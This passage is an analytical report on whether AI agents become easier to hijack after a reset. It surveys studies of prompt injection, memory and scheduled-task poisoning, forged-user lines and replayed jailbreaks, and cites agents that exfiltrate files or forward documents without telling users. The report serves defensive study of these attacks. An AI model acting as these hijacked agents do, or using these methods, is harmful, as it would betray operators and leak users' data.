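# Is an AI agent easier to subvert again after a reset than it was the first time?

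## What does a reset erase, and why might that help an attacker?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by reading and sending email, browsing the web, editing files or making payments for its operator, the person or company that runs it. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, describes such systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect the real world and as possibly susceptible to hijacking. Hijacking, or subversion, means getting an agent to act for an attacker and against the people it works for. An operator who discovers a subversion can reset the agent, which means restarting it from a clean state without its earlier context or stored memories. One argument is that the reset makes the attacker's next attempt easier than the first, because it erases whatever the agent might have learned from the attack but takes nothing from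 the attacker.

Attackers mainly use two methods. In a jailbreak, the person typing to the model words a request to get past the rules its makers trained into it. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads as it works, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, and NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for injections that lead an agent into harmful actions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that safety research began with jailbreaks and turned to prompt injection once models gained access to outside content. Injection is the more troublesome of the two for agents, because the attacker needs no account and no conversation, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

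### Why a model starts each session blank

A language model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, do not change while people use it. A program sends the model some text, the model returns more text, and the exchange leaves nothing behind in the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer's program has to send the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that conversation need not even have come from Claude; the developer can write them. What looks like memory within a chat is a transcript that the model reads afresh each time. (A newer option, in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

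An agent carries information from one session to the next only if software outside the model stores it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls all the code that runs between calls to the model the "harness". This code assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools, and reads and writes the memory. Whether a reset removes the traces of an attack depends on the harness and on everything the harness can reach.

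### Where an attack can leave a trace

An agent's current context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come first), the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. Starting a new session clears the conversation and the tool results. Rewinding a session partway is less reliable. Shah and Kathrotia report tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept some of its cached working state after the harness had abandoned a line of work. That leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them.

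Deleting a single item from a running session is harder still. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted the stored record of a piece of information, but the agent leaked it as often as before, in 86% to 100% of cases, because it had already worked the information into summaries and plans. Telling the agent to forget looked much better when they tested the agent with one question, but failed completely when they used six. When they redacted the source text, the agent still acted on a revoked preference in 80% of episodes without ever producing the forbidden words.

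Starting a new session does not erase memory files, because they are stored outside the session. The harness loads them into the model's context each time a session starts, and *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that the agent can itself update the files it will later load. Consumer products also keep memories separate from chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated on a commercial product, Amazon Bedrock Agent, that an attacker can use prompt injection to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory.

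Scheduled tasks go further, because they start the agent when no user is present. In Nanobot, an open-source assistant that Xu, Wang and colleagues tested, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent carries out the tasks in a file it wrote earlier. Restarting the software does not help by itself. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests based on the fact that a restart clears the conversation held in working memory but leaves the files on disk. Those files may include a recurring job, set up by an attacker, that copies the user's files to an outside address.

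Ordinary work files can carry an attack too. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes attackers who use an add-on package, or skill, to make the agent write false facts or extra requirements into its documents, which then steer a later session. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that such effects usually remain after the skill that caused them is removed. A restart has no effect on systems beyond the agent's own disk, so it can't undo an email the agent has sent.

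The remaining places belong to the operator or the model's provider:

- **The system prompt** survives a reset, because the harness loads it again. In some designs it is not as separate from the agent's memory as one would like. Nanobot inserts the memory file into the system prompt on every turn, with a directive to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation.
- **Classifiers**, separate models that screen what goes into or comes out of the agent, run outside it and are unaffected.
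- **The weights** stay as they were, though a provider may later train on the conversations. OpenAI may do so with personal ChatGPT accounts when the user has left the relevant setting on, and by default does not with business ones.
- **Logs** survive if the operator keeps them where the agent cannot write. Shah and Kathrotia insist on a separate store because a rollback would otherwise cut away the evidence. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and OpenAI may also use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes even in a temporary chat.

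### Resets that are only partial

Many operations that a user would naturally take for a reset clear only the first of these places. Xu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, CarryoverBench, to measure what happens next. The attacker gets one piece of text in front of the agent and then disappears. The benchmark has 12 everyday settings, such as email, banking and code review, and 101 attack tasks, of which 35 aim at immediate harm, 30 at harm through a scheduled task and 36 at harm through long-term memory. For the last two kinds the attack has to succeed twice, once in getting the agent to write the instruction down (planting) and once in getting a later session to act on it (triggering). The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what was wanted, is then

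attack success rate = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant).

After each planting, the experimenters ran five fresh sessions on the same workspace. On the memory tasks, attackers planted an instruction in GPT-5.4's memory in 8.3% of attempts, and the attack fired at the same rate in all five sessions. With Qwen3-235B, they planted an instruction in 66.7% of attempts, and the attack fired in 39% to 47%. None of the five models showed a steady decline across sessions, because each new session wiped the chat history but reloaded the file that held the entire attack.

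The trigger rates on the memory tasks are an upper limit for a user whose requests change topic, because every follow-up request was on the same topic as the planted instruction. The scheduled tasks run regardless of what the user does. The models tested are also not the newest, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have successors, but the mechanism depends more on the harness than on the model. When the experimenters told agents at the start of a session that they could inspect and edit their own memory and task files, the agents never voluntarily deleted anything across the five rounds. Moving the memory tasks to a second harness, Hermes, cut the attack success rate from 52.8% to 27.8% on Qwen3-235B and from 22.2% to 5.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though every model tested there remained vulnerable to some of the attacks.

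Correcting the agent in conversation is less effective. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a standing preference for a risky tool in the memory of agents that ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each under two development frameworks. After an agent misbehaved, they corrected it in the conversation. In all six combinations of model and framework, the bad behaviour returned in 100% of trials when a later task led the agent to retrieve the planted memory. Agents with clean or harmless memories never misbehaved. The default system prompt told agents to give stored preferences priority, but the attack still worked in at least 94.4% of trials when that instruction was removed in a related test. Storing the operator's rules separately from user preferences, and telling the agent that the rules take priority, reduced the attack's success rate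 to 2.8% for Claude under one framework but left it at 100% for Gemini under the other.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that routine trimming, summarising and ranking of memories do not reliably remove planted instructions either. Operators also won't always know that there is something to remove. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent picks up a rule from an imported note and, in a later session, writes the expense summary its user asked for. The summary is complete and in order, except that it names the wrong company as the recipient of the money.

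### The full reset, and the argument about it

After a partial reset, the attacker doesn't need to subvert the agent again because the first subversion never ended. This is a serious clean-up failure, but it doesn't show whether a second attack is easier than a first. Isolating that question requires a full reset, in which the operator clears everything the agent could have written for its own later use.

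| Where a trace can remain | Does a new session clear it? | Does a full reset clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and tool results | Yes, if the server also drops its cache | Yes |
| Memory files | No | Yes |
| Scheduled tasks | No | Yes |
| Files in the agent's workspace | No | Yes, from a clean copy |
| Outside systems the agent has changed | No | No |
| System prompt | No | No, the operator's own text returns |
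| Classifiers | No | No |
| Model weights | No | No |
| Operator's logs | No | No |

Yao and colleagues define exact forgetting for an agent. They treat the agent's state after step *t* as a function of its previous state and its latest input, *R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ). Suppose an attack arrives at step τ of a session of *T* steps. Forgetting is exact if the agent ends in the state it would have reached by receiving every input except the attack. Restoring the state from just before the attack and replaying the rest without it achieves this in *T* − τ + 1 steps. A full reset returns the agent to *R*₀, its state before any input, so it erases the harmless history too. The agent retains nothing of the attack in either case.

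The argument that this helps the attacker has five premises.

1. The reset removes the agent's memory of the attack.
2. That memory would have made the agent warier, meaning less likely to fall for an attack because it had met it before.
3. The attacker keeps the attack.
4. The attack works again on the reset agent.
5. The defender has changed nothing that matters.

Therefore, an attacker can subvert the same agent more easily after a reset than the first time, when the attacker also had to find an attack that worked.

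Premise 1 is true by definition if the reset is a full one. Together, premises 1 and 2 show only that the agent is as easy to subvert as it was the first time, because it had no memory of the attack then either. The second attempt is easier because the attacker can skip the search for an attack that works, and that advantage comes from premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 and 2 rule out the wariness that an agent with its memory intact might have brought to the second encounter. Whether remembering an attack makes an agent wary is an empirical question. If it doesn't, premise 2 is false and the defender loses nothing by resetting the agent, but subverting it again could still be easier. The conclusion does depend on premise 4, and the main reason to believe premise 4 is premise 5.

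Suppose a small firm has an email assistant that sorts incoming mail, drafts replies and can forward attachments. On Monday, after several failed messages, an attacker sends one whose hidden instructions lead the assistant to forward the firm's tax documents to an outside address. (*OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2025) reports that OpenAI has used much the same scenario to explain the danger.) On Tuesday the operator notices the outgoing email and gives the assistant a full reset. On Wednesday the attacker sends Monday's successful message again, unchanged (a replay).

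The assistant now has no record of Monday (premise 1). A note about the message might have led it to treat similar ones with suspicion (premise 2). The attacker still has the message and knows which of several attempts succeeded (premise 3). The same model receives the same words under the same system prompt, so it will probably respond as it did before (premise 4). Despite the effort on Tuesday, the operator has not blocked the sender, changed the system prompt or reported the message to the provider (premise 5). The attacker needed several emails to succeed on Monday, but will probably need only one on Wednesday.

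The attacker may not need to send anything after the reset. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) discuss a poisoned document that is still in the mailbox when the agent restarts, so the agent reads it again. They propose giving the restarted agent a record of what misled it, but a full reset erases that record. Deleting the message would also work, provided that someone has found it. Premise 5 can also fail without any action by the operator. OpenAI describes a cycle in which it looks for new attacks on its own browsing agent and ships mitigations, so the assistant may be better protected after a restart than it was before.

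The example would work the same way if the assistant were newly installed rather than reset. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a game theory paper, observes that one can run multiple copies of an AI and erase its memory, situations that people and animals rarely face. The two are equivalent here because, after a full reset, the firm's assistant has the same weights, system prompt, tools and empty memory as a copy that has never encountered the attacker. If both receive Monday's message in the same surroundings, the attack is equally likely to succeed on either. An attacker with a working message can therefore try it on other copies without waiting for a reset. For the same reason, experiments that repeat one attack across fresh sessions of a model provide direct evidence about premise 4.

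An attack that worked once can fail after a reset, even when its chance of success is the same. Xu, Wang and colleagues ran their models at the setting meant to remove randomness from the output, but the memory attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fired in 16.7% of tasks in some rounds and 22.2% in others. The chances also stop being equal as soon as the operator or the provider changes something for one copy and not the other.

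## Does remembering an attack make an agent, or a person, harder to turn again?

Premise 2 is that an agent is less likely to fall for an attack it remembers, so a reset removes a real protection. In the most direct test, Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, gave agents a short written record of an earlier encounter with an attacker and then attacked them. A record of having refused made an agent much harder to subvert, but a record of having complied made it much easier.

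### Agents with a written past

Han's attacker was an AI agent that contacted its targets through A2A, a protocol that lets agents send one another tasks. It asked the target to install a tool, then to use it. A target that did both would send the attacker confidential files, which were decoys. All the targets in the memory experiment ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside one of two harnesses, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or OpenClaw (an open-source assistant).

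In three of the four set-ups, the harness put a strong warning on the incoming message that it was untrusted, and the system prompt explained the warning. In the fourth, a weak label named only the channel the message came through. In one of the set-ups with a strong warning, the attacker also added a forged line that presented the message as the user's own. Han picked these combinations because the attack's success rate had ranged widely across them when the agents had no memory, from 10% to 85%.

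Han then tested the attack on each set-up under four memory conditions: a record of refusing, a record of complying, and both records in either order. With 20 runs per combination, the four set-ups and four conditions gave 320 runs. For the comparison without memory, Han reused 80 runs from the paper's main experiment.

The paper calls the two records "failure" and "success", from the attacker's point of view, and gives their wording in an appendix. Both have the same date and the same opening sentence, which neutrally describes the attacker's request as a routine task from another agent. The failure record ends with the agent refusing and not using the tool, while the success record ends with the agent using the tool without errors and returning the results. Neither record identifies the request as an attack, gives a reason for the decision or mentions any harm. Han therefore tested the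 effect of a precedent rather than a warning.

The table shows the share of runs in which the model did not refuse, including runs in which it complied only partly or the harness blocked it afterwards.

| Set-up | No memory | Refused before | Complied before | Both, compliance written first | Both, refusal written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
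| Claude Code, strong warning, forged line | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong warning | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| All four | 40.0% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

The attacker obtained the files in none of the 80 runs with a record of refusal and in 67.5% of those with a record of compliance. When the agent had both records, they roughly cancelled out in three of the set-ups. Their order made little difference, so the model was not simply following the latest entry. The exception is OpenClaw with the weak label, where agents with both records complied with the attack in 80% and 90% of runs, against 55% with no memory. Only the 90% figure differs significantly from 55% (p = 0.031), and Han treats groups of 20 runs as descriptive. Still, one remembered compliance may outweigh one remembered refusal when little else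 in the context gives reason for suspicion.

The no-memory column is the weakest part of the comparison. Han selected the set-ups partly for their extreme results, and a set-up that scored 10% or 85% in 20 runs would probably score closer to the middle on a rerun. Model services also change over time. When Han repeated an earlier measurement on OpenClaw, the share of attacks that obtained the files had risen from 35% to 73% across five models, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate barely changed. Neither problem affects the contrast between refusal and compliance, because both columns come from the memory experiment. The 75-percentage-point gap between them is too large to be chance (p ≈ 10⁻²³).

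### Which record does the reset erase?

A full reset moves the agent from any column to the no-memory column. If *b*₀ is the attacker's chance of success against an agent with no memory and *b*ₘ is the chance against one with memory *m*, the reset changes the attacker's chance by *b*₀ − *b*ₘ. Averaged over Han's four set-ups, erasing the memory of refusing raises it by about 34 percentage points, and erasing the memory of complying lowers it by about 41. Erasing both memories lowers it by 1 to 4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

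The agents differ in a way that the averages don't show, and the difference favours premise 2. Losing a record of refusal lowers the refusal rate by only 10 points for the two agents that already refused 90% of attacks without any memory, but by 80 points for the agent that faced the forged line. Wariness helps most when an agent is easy to subvert without it, and an agent that has just been subverted is more likely than most to be of that kind.

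The problem with premise 2 is that such an agent will seldom have a record of refusal to lose. A subverted agent has done what the attacker wanted, usually without recognising the attack, so any memory it writes for itself will normally describe a completed task. The email assistant from the earlier example would have noted on Monday that it forwarded the tax documents as requested. If Han's figures apply here, wiping that note on Tuesday would lower the attacker's chances on Wednesday.

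If the assistant had recorded refusing the attacker's failed emails, however, its memory would contain several refusals followed by a compliance. The closest condition in the experiment had both records, with the refusal written first, and its result was close to that of an agent with no memory. But the assistant may have ignored the failed emails without recognising them as attacks, in which case it would have no refusals on record.

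### Other models and other kinds of memory

Han wrote the two records by hand. An earlier paper of Han's, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), instead used the memory that a successful attack had left in an agent running on the model Kimi-K2.7-Code. Han copied that memory into an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused the same attack in all 20 earlier runs. With the copied memory, the attack succeeded in 7 of 20 runs. When Han labeled the memory as untrusted, the agent again refused every time.

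A third paper, *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. It tested whether agents would use an already installed malicious tool during an ordinary task. The tool carried a warning to inspect it first and to leave it alone if the agent couldn't do so. In some runs, the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user had approved the tool. With the warning alone, agents used the tool in 9.4% of 180 runs. Adding the false memory raised that to 61.7%. Adding a further note, that past records were unverified and did not count as approval, lowered it to 4.4%.

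The overall figure of 61.7% combines three models that behaved quite differently:

| Model | Warning only | Warning and false memory | Warning, false memory and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.3% | 78.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reacted most strongly to memory here, and it was the only model in the memory experiment of *The Envelope Layer*, so the effects in that experiment could be much smaller on a model like GLM-5.3. Instead of wiping an agent's memory, operators could also keep it and add the note telling the agent not to treat it as permission. The note might also weaken a useful record of refusal, but Han did not test this.

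All three papers come from one researcher and largely the same test environment, but other groups have found the same asymmetry with different methods. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories of only harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. On a benchmark of browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the harmful tasks without the memories and 23% with them, while GPT-4o went from 37% to 50%. Both models are now old. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and most of the rates returned to roughly where they had started.

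Their explanation is that nearly all of these memories are examples of completing tasks, so an agent that retrieves several of them sees a pattern of acting and little that would suggest holding back. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which agents follow the records they retrieve and so repeat the errors in those records in new tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the attack success rate against a coding agent rose from 0.6% to 20.6% as it accumulated memories. Deliberate manipulation can also raise the rate. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports an average of 3.9% for agents without memory and about 18% to 25% for agents whose memory a malicious user could shape through conversation.

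These experiments mostly test harmful requests rather than prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about premise 2. But they undermine the assumption behind it that an agent with its memory intact is at least as safe as a blank one. A reset also clears months of ordinary work from an agent's memory, and based on these experiments, that alone may make the agent somewhat harder to subvert.

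Zhao and colleagues also tested memories of harmful tasks. Records of carrying out such tasks made agents steadily less safe, while records of refusing them held the attack success rate down, even when mixed with records of compliance. However, agents with records of refusal completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. Premise 2 is therefore right about records of refusal, but an agent may not keep them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that software which ranks memories by their usefulness for everyday tasks may give safety notes low scores and gradually drop them, so an agent could lose its wariness without any reset.

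### Agents that met the same attack twice

The experiments in *Bad Memory* come closer to premise 2 because the agents wrote their own records of the first encounter. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in a file that the agent trusted, then gave the agent three tasks, each in a new session. The instruction applied to the first and third tasks, and the second was unrelated. Anything the agent had written to its files carried over between sessions. The researchers ran ten trials for each model and attack.

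One instruction called for code that exposed the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in 60% of first encounters and 100% of second ones. The researchers attribute the rise to the program the agent had written the first time, which already contained the harmful code and made the instruction look normal. The program was a record of compliance, like Han's, but in a work file instead of a diary.

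GPT-5.2's rate on the same attack instead fell from 30% to 0%. The agent had deleted the planted instruction and written itself a rule never to add code that reads secrets. This is the best example in this literature of an agent acquiring something like wariness from an attack, and a full reset would erase the rule. But the drop doesn't prove that the rule worked, because the agent no longer had a malicious instruction to follow by the second encounter.

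The rate can also fall the second time for reasons other than wariness. Another planted instruction was to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. Haiku's rate for that attack fell from 80% to 10% because it found the package already installed in the second session.

The same researchers tested whether resisting one attack makes an agent more suspicious of a different one. Claude Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when it came after the attack on the private key, which Opus had resisted. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 50% and 0%. The researchers suggest that the first attack made the models more cautious. If so, the effect was narrow, because Opus still installed the package in 70% of trials after resisting a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in 90% of trials after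 resisting the attack on the private key.

A remembered refusal could help an attacker who comes back with a smaller request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had nine models refuse a large request, then sent a reduced version in the same conversation. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when it came with no history. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% with no history to 1.7% after a refusal. The requests were for critical opinions about institutions, not attempts to subvert an agent. When Jordan repeated the test with requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's rate fell by 13.3 points. Still, the first result is a reason not to assume that Han's record of refusal would protect agents as well against a variant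 as it did against the same request.

### A memory of having been exploited

The memory that matters most to the argument is a record that the agent complied with a request, that the request was an attack, and that harm followed. None of these experiments gave an agent such a record. An operator who has discovered a subversion could write one in a minute, and Han's design would need only one more condition to test its effect.

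Two of Han's results suggest that a record describing the attack and its consequences would make the agent harder to turn again. A single sentence can have a large effect when the agent reads it in a trusted place, as Han's note about unverified records did. Such a record would also give the agent more information than Han's record of refusal, which cut the rate from 40.0% to 6.2% without any explanation.

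But the record would also contain a precedent for complying, and Han's experiment with both records shows that a precedent can offset a refusal. In the experiments on planted preferences described earlier, users corrected the agent in conversation, but it misbehaved again as soon as it retrieved the old memory. A warning would therefore probably work better if it replaced the original record than if it were stored beside it. The warning might also make an email assistant reluctant to forward attachments that its owner wants forwarded, which is the drawback that Zhao and colleagues observed.

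A clear warning would probably make the agent harder to subvert with an exact replay of the attack, so premise 2 would be true in that case. But the warning would exist only because a person had worked out what happened and written it down, and that person could equally well store it somewhere a reset does not erase, such as the system prompt.

### What people learn from being fooled

Premise 2 is intuitive because we expect someone who has lost money to a swindler to be more careful the next time. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, offers some support. Users who noticed an attack were far more likely than the rest to have had bad experiences with AI before. This is only a correlation, and naturally suspicious people may both notice more attacks and remember more bad experiences. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) has stronger evidence from an online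 game in which players used a language model to protect accounts and could read every attack against them. After a breach, players changed their defences, and the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

Those players were paying attention and knew exactly what had beaten them, but office workers learn less from falling for phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation received ten rounds of simulated phishing emails. Employees in the training groups who fell for an email got a lesson on the spot. They later failed only about two percentage points less often than employees who got no training, and most people spent very little time on the lesson.

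Fraudsters see people who have already lost money as promising targets, and they trade lists of them. Some of these victims then hear from a stranger who offers to recover their money for a fee. The first fraud may only have revealed who was susceptible, without making anyone more gullible, just as a successful attack on an AI agent reveals a weakness that was already there.

In espionage, a first success can make the second easier. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, argues that CIA officers should recruit spies using principles from the psychology of influence. One of these is commitment and consistency, the tendency of people who have agreed to something to keep acting in line with it. A recruit who has handed over one document will find it awkward to disown that act. The recruiter also gains a cruder form of leverage, because the recruit now has a betrayal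 to hide.

Commitment seems to affect language models too. Jordan cites a study of 126,000 conversations in which it was the most effective of seven principles of influence at getting models to grant objectionable requests. Han's record of compliance may work in a similar way. But commitment requires a memory of the first step, which a full reset erases from an AI agent. Blackmail requires a target who fears exposure, and nobody has shown that AI agents do. After a full reset, an attacker who had relied on commitment would have to start the persuasion again, though with a good idea of what had worked.

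People can also stay wary of something they don't remember. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported an informal observation of one patient with severe amnesia. He had pricked her hand with a hidden pin while greeting her, and when he later offered his hand again, she drew hers back, although she could not recall the pinprick. The pinprick had changed something in her brain that her amnesia didn't affect. An attack on a language model doesn't change its weights, so after a full reset the model has no such caution unless someone has since retrained it.

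## How often does a proven attack work a second time?

An attack that worked once may not work again after a full reset (premise 4), even if neither the operator nor the provider changes anything, because the first success may have been luck. When researchers repeated successful attacks unchanged, the attacks worked again about 15% to 52% of the time on chat models from 2024, and at least half the time on agents running on Claude and GPT models from 2025. Those rates are far higher than the success rate of a new attempt.

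### Why the same message can get different responses

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token. Each token influences the ones after it, so one unusual draw early in a reply can turn a refusal into compliance.

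The effect can be large even without an attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 100 harmful requests in plain words, 100 times each at temperature 1. The model complied at least once with 52 of the requests.

Temperature 0 reduces this variation but does not remove it. Computers round numbers during arithmetic, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can change with how a server groups its users' requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) put 20 harmless questions to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack's outcome probably varies less than the wording, since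 two differently worded replies can reflect the same decision.

A provider can also update a hosted model, or the software around it, without telling the operator. Monteuuis and colleagues list differences between versions of a provider's interface as a source of variation they did not test. Such changes can help either the attacker or the defender, and they may be why Han's attack on OpenClaw succeeded more often when Han repeated the measurement.

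Finally, an agent reads more than the attack. When the firm's email assistant receives Monday's message again on Wednesday, the rest of the inbox will be different, and its user may have asked for something else. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, suggests that these differences often matter little. CAISI's testers developed injections using one set of user tasks, and the injections also worked on tasks they had held back and in three other simulated environments.

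### Sending successful jailbreaks again

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report an early measurement of replay in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program generated up to 10,000 superficial variations of a harmful request and stopped when one got a harmful answer. They then sent each successful prompt another 100 times, unchanged. They did the same with requests presented as images. The table shows how often the replays worked.

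| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Average | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the six models' rates because the paper's own averages are inconsistent. For text at temperature 1, it gives about 20% in one place, 30% in another and 32% in a third.

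These rates are low partly because of how the program searched. If it tries thousands of variations that each have a small chance of working, the first to work will often be an ordinary one that succeeded by chance. Replays are still useful to an attacker because they work far more often than a single plain request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replays worked 46.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a plain request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, replays worked 14.9% of the time and plain requests never succeeded.

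At temperature 0, the average rose only slightly, but each prompt worked either almost every time or almost never, so an attacker would learn a lot from a single replay. At temperature 1, more of the prompts fell in between, so an attacker could infer less about the next replay from one failure.

All six models are old, and the experiment tested jailbreaks of chat models rather than injections into agents. But each attempt was a separate request, so the model had no record of earlier attempts, as an agent would have none after a full reset.

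### Rerunning successful prompt injections

The best evidence on agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to subvert agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen.

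In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The participant could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers would know. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

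The researchers then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once more on the model it had originally beaten and once on each of the others, but didn't run computer-use attacks on models that cannot read images. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, but for the Claude and GPT families at least 50% worked again. That rate was similar to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models that were much easier to subvert in the competition, so a model's resistance to new attacks did little to predict its resistance to replays.

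The contrast is greatest for Claude Opus 4.5, where about 0.5% of attempts succeeded during the competition, compared with at least 50% of replays. Only 44 of the selected attacks came from Opus 4.5, and the researchers reran each one once, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The 0.5% includes beginners' attempts and experts' early experiments, so a skilled attacker's chance with a new attack would be higher.

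Other features of the reruns affect how well they represent a replay against a reset agent:

- The conversation around the attack stayed the same, whereas a real agent would usually be working on something new. This probably makes the measured rates too high.
- In some scenarios a language model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls, so those results could differ between runs even though the attack did not.
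- A rerun could fail because the agent carried out the harmful action but mentioned it to the user. An attacker who only wants the tax documents might not care.
- The researchers asked providers to turn off their classifiers, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. An agent with both in place could behave differently.

Grading errors may also have made some attacks look less repeatable than they were. A language model scored the agent's final reply in most scenarios, and such a model can pass a reply once and fail the same reply the next time. Monteuuis and colleagues examined this problem with jailbreaks of five open-weight models. They counted an attack as consistent only if a judging model labelled the result harmful every time it was asked. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the measured attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage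 points. This drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge changing its verdict, not from the attacks. Attackers don't need a judge, since they can see whether the documents have arrived.

### When the reset agent runs on a different model

If an operator restarts an agent on a different model, the Arena's transfer results are a better guide than its reruns. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so switching away from a resistant model could leave the agent just as exposed to the attack that beat it. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier models to attack, worked on Opus 4.5 0% of the time and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time, which suggests that a more resistant model would stop most attacks found on a weak one.

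Some of this transfer may have occurred because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others. Newer models can also be more resistant. Of the selected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, while 45% worked on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What one success tells the attacker

A replay has a better chance than a new attack because attacks differ in quality, and a success is evidence that this one is good. Let *p* be the probability that a particular attack works on the reset agent, and suppose the attacker picks a new attack at random from a range of candidates. The average chance that it works is E[*p*]. The chance that it works twice in a row is E[*p*²], since a full reset leaves nothing from the first attempt to influence the second. The chance that an attack works again, given that it has worked once, is therefore

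Pr(works again | worked once) = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*].

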